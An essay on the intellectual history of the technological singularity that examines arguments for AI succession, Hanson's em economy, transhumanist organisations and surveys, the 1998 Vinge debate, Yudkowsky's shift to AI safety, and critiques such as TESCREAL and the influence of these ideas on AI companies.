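In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes in the same sentence that people should therefore welcome it with courage and pride. But evolution can explain why something spreads without showing that it is good, since parasites and plagues spread too. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made this point in 1893, when he argued that ethical progress depends on resisting the ways of nature rather than copying them.

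The argument from evolution needs another premise, such as the claim that more intelligence makes the universe better. With that premise, the appeal to evolution is unnecessary, because more intelligence would be good whether or not it came next. The premise is also doubtful. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and his standard example is a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips. Even if the change is inevitable, that is a reason to prepare for it, as people do for earthquakes, but not to welcome it.

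A better argument, from utilitarianism, is that successors might have far more happiness in total. *Eigenism* (2026) calls this the "temptation of replacement" and connects it to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a billion people each have a welfare of 100, and a trillion AIs could each have a welfare of 1, a life barely worth living. The AIs' total welfare would be ten times as large, so comparing totals alone favors replacing the people. *Eigenism* avoids this by giving the most weight to individuals who contribute something irreplaceable, and it recommends integrating AI gradually. This protects people, but it has the ugly consequence that conscious AIs would count for less if they were interchangeable, even though they could suffer as much as unique beings.

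### Hanson's copied workers

The market might also produce a trillion lives barely worth living. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Employers would copy a few hundred of the most productive people many times. As long as an em earned more than it cost to run, someone could profit by making another, so wages would fall until they only just covered the cost of the hardware.

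Cheaper hardware would then lower wages further. If an em costs $40,000 a year to run and computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, competition would cut the wage to about $39 a year after 17 years. That would still cover an em's running costs, but a biological worker would starve on it. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, which would make people with investments rich, but people who own nothing would depend on others.

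Hanson answers that subsistence needn't mean misery. Ems would never have to be hungry or ill, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost very little. He also points out that most people in history lived near subsistence and still found life worth living. That is a fair reply about comfort but not about freedom, because an em that wanted shorter hours would lose its job to a copy that didn't. A worldwide limit on copying could keep wages up, but it would require the kind of agreement that Sutton thinks humanity can't reach.

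Bostrom argues that if minds that never play or rest do more work for the same electricity, they will outcompete minds that play and rest. The cheapest workers may have no conscious experience at all. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a society of technological wonders with nobody there to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". Supporters of succession can reply that consciousness may be essential to high intelligence, in which case competition would preserve it. But no known test could confirm this before the handover to post-biological minds.

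That uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who wants to fill the universe with minds. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reasons that because the universe will remain habitable for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would use up at most 1% of that time. The delay would therefore be worth accepting if it cut the risk of losing everything by one percentage point.

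### Consent and the charge of speciesism

Torres's main objection is that almost nobody has agreed to any of this. Torres says that roughly everyone in the world doesn't want AI to take over, which is rhetoric rather than a survey result. Even so, the objection is decisive against killing people and strong against policies that leave them no way to earn a living. It has much less force if people freely choose to convert or to have no children. But the choice may not stay free, since people who would prefer to remain biological might have to convert to compete.

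Sutton told Patel that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or what their governments do. This is true, but it is an argument for giving them more say. He also warned against feeling entitled because humans were here first.

A stronger form of that warning is the charge that preferring humans is mere prejudice. According to Samuel, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the term famous in his work on animals, argued that a being's suffering matters equally whatever its species, and that ignoring it resembles racism. If machines can suffer, his argument covers them too, and no one could justify torturing a conscious machine on the grounds that it isn't human.

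However, equal concern doesn't support replacing humans with machines, because it also covers the people alive now, nearly all of whom want to go on living and want their children to. Greater intelligence gives a machine no better claim to the planet, just as it gives a neighbour no right to your house. Doubting that machines are conscious means doubting that they have any interests to consider, so it isn't speciesism either.

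Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that anyone who accepted their reasoning and helped them would have changed sides. Many people share this reaction, but people have also used loyalty to their own group to excuse terrible things. Such loyalty can justify refusing to be replaced without justifying cruelty to other minds.

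### Joy's call to relinquish

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. An early look at Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had alarmed him. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could use them without rare materials or large facilities. He also doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be human. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the search for some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that countries complied, and scientists would pledge not to do the work.

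Kurzweil replied that such a broad ban would deprive sick people of cures, require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and drive the research underground. He accepted narrower limits, such as on nanomachines that can reproduce in the wild. Sutton opposes controls on AI because he wants people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and rely on decentralised cooperation. But if anyone is free to build a successor, people who object cannot refuse it.

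Relinquishment has a mixed record. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and a treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. AI may be easier to police than germs for now, because training the most capable systems takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. At the current rate of improvement, a project that needs $1 billion worth of chips today would need about $17 million worth in ten years and less than $300,000 worth in twenty. A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict chip sales as well as the largest projects, and become stricter over time.

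## The transhumanist movement and its organisations

Years before Joy brought the argument to the readers of *Wired*, members of a small movement who called themselves transhumanists were debating on mailing lists whether people should leave biology behind. They held that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, illness and brain size.

Transhumanism is a view about what people ought to do, while belief in a singularity is a prediction. Someone can accept either without the other. A researcher who hopes to double the human lifespan through ordinary medical progress can be a transhumanist without expecting any acceleration. Someone who expects and dreads machines overtaking people believes in a singularity but needn't be a transhumanist. But the two groups overlapped heavily, and their organisations shared founders, members and money.

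### Six organisations

| Organisation | Founders | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropy Institute (1992) | Max More, Tom Morrow | Promote an optimistic, largely libertarian transhumanism | Closed in 2006 |
| World Transhumanist Association (1998) | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Make transhumanism a serious academic subject and bring its groups together | Took the name Humanity+ in 2008 |
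| Singularity Institute (2000) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and soon afterwards make it safe | Became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and now campaigns against building superintelligence |
| Terasem (early 2000s) | Martine and Bina Rothblatt | Preserve people as digital records | Set up a free service for storing such records |
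| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (2004) | James Hughes, Nick Bostrom | Study policy on new technologies, from a broadly left-wing position | Took over the association's academic journal |
| Singularity University (2008) | Ray Kurzweil, Peter Diamandis | Teach leaders about fast-improving technologies | Became a for-profit company that sells courses to executives |

More and Morrow started a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988. According to Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), Morrow coined the word "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The extropians took up the idea of the singularity early. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* has separate entries on uploading, on the singularity and on when it will occur. More, Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky argued with one another on the Extropians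 mailing list. The institute closed because its board decided that its mission was essentially complete.

Bostrom and Pearce wanted an association that academics would respect and that people of any politics could join. From 2001 its members elected the board. Humanity+ still publishes the movement's two main documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and the Transhumanist FAQ.

The extropian Mark Potts, writing as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes in a singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who works to bring a singularity about or to make it go well, which is the usual meaning today. Worley wrote *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas and sent everyone else to the Transhumanist FAQ first. Singularitarians thus began as a branch of the transhumanist movement. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil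 used the word much more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it.

In 2006 the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the institute. In 2012 the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, which does not award degrees, and soon afterwards changed its own name. Of the two organisations, only Singularity University then had "singularity" in its name, and it used the word in Kurzweil's sense of accelerating change.

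Terasem invites people to store photographs, videos and answers to personality questions in a "mindfile", in the hope that future software will turn the file into a conscious version of its owner. This avoids the difficulty of scanning a brain, but a mindfile can contain only what somebody thought to record. The software would have to invent every other memory, as would a language model trained on a diary.

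### What the Declaration and the FAQ commit transhumanists to

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) sets out the movement's principles. Its 22 drafters included More, Morrow, Bostrom and Pearce. Humanity+ adopted the present version, which has eight short articles, in March 2009.

The Transhumanist Declaration does not contain the words "singularity" or "uploading", gives no dates and does not claim that progress is accelerating. Its first article refers only to the "possibility" of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. A bolder version, used by the World Transhumanist Association in the early 2000s, opened with the prediction that technology would radically change humanity.

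Baily and colleagues mention artificial minds once, in the seventh article, where they advocate the well-being of all sentient beings, including "any future artificial intellects". Pearce thinks digital computers will never have minds, but he could still sign this article because it contains no prediction that anyone will build a sentient machine. In the eighth article, Baily and colleagues defend wide personal choice over memory aids, life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and other modifications. These could include uploading, but people can accept the article without believing in it.

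The Declaration therefore commits transhumanists to a mild form of premise 7, that technology could make human life much better and that people should be free to use it. It doesn't require any of the premises about speed. One of its articles also calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, meaning threats of extinction or permanent ruin.

In *FAQ*, a message to the people drafting the transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom (1998) added questions on the singularity and uploading to an existing list because readers wanted to know about the more dramatic ideas. In the 2003 version of the FAQ, he describes the singularity as something that "some thinkers" conjecture. He reports that transhumanists differ widely over how likely Vinge's scenario is, but that nearly all who expect a singularity expect it this century. He also warns that sudden change and unpredictable change are different, and that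 anyone who predicts both must argue for each.

Bostrom is friendlier to uploading. He lists backups, faster thought and freedom from ageing among its advantages, and answers the worry that uploads would lead impoverished lives without bodies by pointing out that they could have virtual ones. He says it is widely accepted that a person survives if their memories and values persist and their earlier states help cause their later ones. That was too confident, since twice as many philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey called uploading death as called it survival. Bostrom also notes that some transhumanists doubt uploading will ever be possible, and that many would decide whether to upload based on the conditions offered.

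The FAQ also contains a more moderate version of the accelerating-returns argument. Bostrom cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who found that many measures of science and technology had doubled about every 15 years since the late nineteenth century. At that pace they would grow about a hundredfold in a century, whereas Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to rise a thousandfold. Price mostly counted papers and scientists, so his figures measure research effort more than results.

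According to the FAQ, the vast majority of transhumanists expected superintelligence within a hundred years, and many expected it well within the first third of this century. The current version, in Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, repeats this. It also keeps the FAQ's answer to "What if it doesn't work?", which is that success isn't all or nothing, because people who fail to become immortal can still live longer and healthier lives. This answer most clearly separates transhumanists from singularitarians, for whom partial success isn't possible because a partial intelligence explosion would not be an intelligence explosion.

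### What the members believed

Hughes (2007) reports in *H+ and Religion* that more than 1,100 members answered the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of 2004 and 2005. About 45% lived in the United States, roughly the same share as in the whole membership. One aim of the surveys was to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) later named support for cognitive enhancement, much longer lives, choice over genes, and uploading among the attitudes that went with the label, but he did not name belief in a singularity.

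The association published a third survey in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical post for the Center for Genetics and Society, notes that 90% of respondents were men. Almost a third predicted that new technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds concluded that a large minority was happy to promote technologies it expected to do terrible harm. The survey only weakly supports that conclusion, because the question combined speed, scale and damage in one statement, and a member who expected a sudden but welcome upheaval might also have agreed. It is more telling that over two-thirds of respondents from the world's main transhumanist association did not predict an abrupt break within 32 years.

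Other polls reached a wider public. In the 2013 article, Hughes reported that almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. By these shares, nearly all the singularitarians were also transhumanists, while around a third of the transhumanists did not support singularitarianism.

Readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) were also cautious about uploading. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* gives interim results from a 2009 poll in which fewer than one in ten agreed that uploading "is bound to happen". Support for uploading could still have been wide, since people can favour a technology without being certain that it will come. Pellissier's *Transhumanists* (2012) describes a larger, Terasem-funded poll that drew 818 responses in nine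 days. Anyone could take part in these polls, so they measure the views of enthusiasts who happened to see them.

### The 1998 argument over Vinge

In 1998 Hanson invited scientists, novelists and fellow transhumanists to criticise Vinge's concept of the singularity. Bostrom divided the concept into three claims: progress becomes almost vertical, superintelligence arrives, and nobody can know beforehand what comes next. He disliked the last claim most, because if people can't foresee any effect of their actions on the world after the singularity, they have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought some things were predictable, because a superintelligence would probably keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake.

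The discussion moved to the Extropians list that September, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about how fast change could happen. Vinge had suggested that progress would speed up because computers run simulations faster than brains do. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years without human brains getting any faster, and had hardly accelerated over the past century even though computers got much faster.

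The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might have been too weak to matter so far. He argued that within a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains, and that problem-solving ability might then rise with it. Hanson answered that even if problem-solving ability did rise this way, and computing kept growing at its current pace, output would double perhaps every two years, or grow by about 41% a year. The world economy was then growing by less than 5% a year. Growth of 41% would have been by far the fastest in history, but Hanson doubted that it was what Vinge had in mind.

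Finney made the better point that we might predict some simple things about posthuman minds even if, as people often suggest, we can understand them no better than an insect understands us. Insects do quite well in a world full of humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, which is usually the right response to a person, without knowing what a person is.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, suggested that the singularity had already happened, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and the companies that build them therefore already do things that no human mind could. People have long produced results beyond any individual's understanding, but a company's staff still think at human speed, and Vinge's argument was about minds without that limit.

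When Vinge joined the discussion, he reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technology kept advancing for another few years, and it would lead to progress that people would find harder to understand than past progress. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast takeoff from large numbers of small connected devices. He considered no singularity the second most likely outcome, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked slower routes, such as gradually enhancing human intelligence, below both.

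Hanson gave up at this point. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge wouldn't defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. The complaint was fair, because Vinge had put "no singularity" second on his list, yet readers of his 1993 paper had good reason to think he was making a confident forecast.

### More's warning about passive believers

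More agreed that people would pass into a posthuman condition, but he expected a surge over years, not a sudden break. In the 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he warned that the idea of a break would lead many otherwise rational people to treat the singularity as a form of salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of people who hoped to live for centuries but didn't exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He thought Vinge's talk of throwing out all the old rules in the blink of an eye came close to promising a "Future Rapture", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

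Max More gave practical reasons to expect slower change. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Forecasters who look only at the technology leave out such delays. He also thought a culture could turn against change and stop it.

Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but not his view that people could stop the process. He replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-run trends, and he compared laws and ethical objections to stones in a river, which the water flows around. This raises the question of why anyone should bother to act. Kurzweil's answer is that technology can still go badly wrong on the way. He regards the singularity's arrival as almost certain but its results as open, so people still have reason to act.

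His evidence about wars is weaker than it looks because both world wars ended before any country had a large nuclear arsenal. They show that technology can survive the loss of tens of millions of people, but not that it could survive a nuclear war.

### Pearce's biology and Hughes's politics

Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, but he does not accept the accelerating-returns argument's claim that minds will become post-biological. He denies that digital computers can have minds, on grounds concerning the unity of experience. If he is right, uploads would experience nothing, so he wants to change living brains instead. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes ending suffering throughout the living world, with drugs in the short run and by rewriting the genomes of humans and other animals in the long run. People would still feel better at some times than at others,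 which Pearce calls living on "gradients of bliss", but nobody would ever feel bad.

Pearce's programme doesn't need a singularity or a deadline, but it does need extraordinary control over nature, since rewriting the genome of every animal that can suffer would mean redesigning whole ecosystems. He is also more ambitious than most singularitarians. He has more faith in biology as a material for minds, though he is less willing to accept how evolution has used it.

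Hughes, a sociologist who served as the association's secretary, disagreed politically with the extropians, who trusted markets and individual choice. In his "democratic transhumanism", he also defends the right to modify oneself, but argues that governments should regulate the technologies and make sure poor people get them. The FAQ is closer to his view. It says that a society concerned about unequal access should use progressive taxes and public funding, perhaps including publicly funded genetic enhancements, rather than ban the technologies.

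Whether Hughes's politics can work depends partly on how fast change comes. A legislature might take ten years to create a public programme for life extension, which is soon enough if people become posthuman over several decades, as More expected, but too late if everything changes in a week. Hughes therefore has a practical reason, as well as an intellectual one, to resist the idea of a sudden break. In a later history of the movement's politics, he classes "Singularitarian millennialism" separately from his own position. He also worries about violence, since religious and secular groups alike now believe that humanity's whole future is at stake.

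### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted a singularity as soon as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day and he thought a superintelligence could prevent those deaths. He also expected it to be good, reasoning that if there are objective facts about what is right, a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them and act on them. In that case, making it safe would take no special effort.

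Within about eight months of founding the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky began to doubt that a superintelligence would automatically have good goals. He came to think, as Bostrom does, that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal. Designers would therefore have to give a superintelligence good goals on purpose, and nobody knew how. He moved the institute's work from building AI to what he called Friendly AI, which meant working out how to make a superintelligence safe before anyone built one.

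He later concluded that this work was going far too slowly. In *Time* magazine in 2023 he called for governments to shut down the training of the largest AI systems everywhere. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about less than the book's title suggests. He still believes premise 4, that machines beyond human level would leave people behind, and his alarm depends on it. He gave up the belief that greater intelligence brings better values. He hasn't abandoned transhumanism, since he would like people to use biology to make themselves more intelligent, partly so that they could solve the problem of safe AI. His history also shows that someone who believes in an intelligence explosion may want either to race towards one or to ban it.

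### The singularity as a salvation story

Outsiders have long compared the singularity to religion. The novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" is the best-known version. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that in ancient Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world, believers feel alienated from a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and expect to enter it in new, purified bodies. He found the same structure in Moravec and Kurzweil, for whom biology is the corrupt world, the perfect one runs on computers, and uploading supplies the new body. Geraci was more interested in the story's effects, such as winning attention and money for robotics, and didn't conclude that the forecasts were false.

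In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess criticises Kurzweil's story of a universe that moves through fixed stages towards a goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. Bess compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, who also gave history a destination. Such a story is comforting because it makes past suffering part of something worthwhile. Bess thinks it rests on faith, since only someone who stood outside history and saw the whole of it could confirm it.

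Bess's second objection is that Kurzweil has no sense of tragedy. He argues that nobody should talk about the glorious destiny of the species after October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. People might fill their part of the universe with radioactive waste instead of filling the universe with intelligence.

Transhumanists have replied to this. In the FAQ, Bostrom admits that transhumanism can do some of what religion does, such as give people a sense of purpose, but notes that it relies on science and engineering and must give up its claims if the evidence goes against them. Kurzweil says his forecasts come from data on computing. He also told More that the religious longing for salvation might exist "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". That is his weakest reply, because an event that hasn't happened can't explain what people longed for thousands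 of years ago.

A resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, even though people have always told stories about fire destroying the world. Bess's objection works well against Kurzweil's story that intelligence is destined to spread through the universe, but it doesn't address his claims about the price of computing or the date of human-level AI. Anyone can check those claims, and some have turned out wrong.

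Still, the resemblance is a good reason to look for wishful thinking. Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, when he will be 97, just within a very long life. But when Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to place human-level AI late in their own lifetimes, they found no such pattern. Some transhumanists, including More, worried about the problem before outsiders raised it. Sandberg warned in the 1990s that "we cannot predict anything about the post-singularity world" can end a discussion just as "it is the will of God" does.

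### A choice presented as inevitable

Fisher and Severini (2025) object on political grounds in *Making AI Inevitable*. They divide writers on the future of AI into sceptics and "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is certain, and weak ones only think it likely. Even weak transformationalists must argue that intelligence doesn't require biology, that very long historical trends are a fair guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Fisher and Severini doubt that science can settle any of these claims.

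They trace the strong view to Vinge, who in 1983 was more confident that a singularity would come than about how it would happen. They also discuss an earlier example, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly the world's use of coal was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

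They argue that even careful writers can adopt these assumptions without noticing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments from trends and relied on surveys of experts. But only 31% of the people he and a colleague approached replied to their survey, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend such conferences are likely to take the singularity seriously already, so a survey of them may repeat the singularitarians' forecast instead of testing it.

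Their main worry is that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. If a company thinks somebody will certainly build superintelligence, it has a strong reason to build it first. Once enough companies and governments reason this way, they create the race each took for granted. People who recognise that the outcome is uncertain have more freedom to choose.

This is a strong argument against Kurzweil's river analogy and Sutton's claim that succession can't be stopped, but it is less fair to the rest of the movement. Max More said outright that the singularity was not inevitable. The FAQ comes closer to the mistake when it calls it "almost inevitable" that people will one day be able to become posthuman, but it means only that they will have the option, provided civilisation continues to prosper.

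Singularitarians can also reply that the race is real whether or not anyone believes superintelligence is inevitable, since even a company that thinks it unlikely may not want to risk a rival getting it. That is true, so a change of attitude alone won't end the race. But competitors who fear one another can sometimes make agreements, and they won't try to negotiate one if they think the race can't be stopped.

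Fisher and Severini go too far in presenting the disagreement as mostly philosophical, because researchers can measure how fast computing gets cheaper, how much each researcher contributes to growth, and how much work AI systems can do. Such evidence has already counted against several of Kurzweil's dates, and against sceptics too. Modis, for example, fitted an S-curve that had internet use in the United States levelling off at around 72% of the population, but actual use has since passed 90%.

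### The TESCREAL grouping

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism
- extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
- rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking
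- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with money and careers
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, funders and a vision of a posthuman utopia. They argue that this vision descends from eugenics and that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined purposes instead, because nobody can properly test the safety of a machine meant to do everything.

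The claim about people is easy to support, since Bostrom alone co-founded two of the six organisations in the table and his work helped to inspire longtermism. Evidence also supports the link with eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society and later its president. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996.

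In the FAQ, Bostrom condemns the forced sterilisations of the early twentieth century and the racial and class prejudice behind them. He defends parents' right to choose and would let the state interfere only in extreme cases. But he also writes that parents may have a moral duty to use safe genetic methods to have healthier children. Disability activists fear that such a duty could turn into social pressure even if no law enforced it.

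The grouping works less well as a description of what people believe. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, traces a change in the movement's ideas. The extropians of the 1990s hoped for limitless growth and trusted free individuals and markets to produce it. Later writers such as Bostrom feared that the same technologies could end humanity, and wanted institutions to control them. A single label hides this change, which matters for policy because More's early followers would have opposed the international controls on AI that Yudkowsky now demands.

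The label also hides disagreements between people who belonged to the same organisation at the same time. Pearce and Bostrom co-founded an association, but Pearce denies that uploads could have experiences, while Bostrom thinks they probably could. Hughes wants the welfare state to pay for enhancements that extropians would leave to the market.

Torres can reply that nearly everyone in these disputes wants posthumans of some kind to inherit the future, and that they disagree mainly about which kind and how safely. Yudkowsky's hopes for enhanced humans fit that description. So Gebru and Torres are right that the movements share an ambition, but it can't explain the race to build AI, because some of the people trying hardest to stop the race share it too.

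### What the AI companies kept

This movement has had some influence on today's AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of the company's first investors. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Kurzweil has worked at Google since 2012.

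The word "singularity" is now fairly rare in the industry. Altman is the main exception. He published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025, and a year later he said that we were already in one. Companies more often say they are building "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". OpenAI's charter defines the former as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to AISafety.info, AI safety researchers have also largely dropped "singularity", because people used it inconsistently. They prefer "intelligence explosion", which is Good's term, and "takeoff", which Vinge and the extropians were already using in the 1990s.

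The assumptions behind the singularity have persisted even as the word has faded from use. Fisher and Severini cite Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which describes technological progress as exponential and unstoppable. They find similar reasoning in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman distances himself from singularitarians, but he too assumes that technology will keep growing exponentially whatever people do.

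Company leaders have taken up the claim about speed much more readily than the claim about minds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one reason in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take the benefits of AI less seriously, and he disliked hearing company leaders speak like prophets leading their people to salvation. He considered uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but left it out of his forecast because he didn't expect it within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI.
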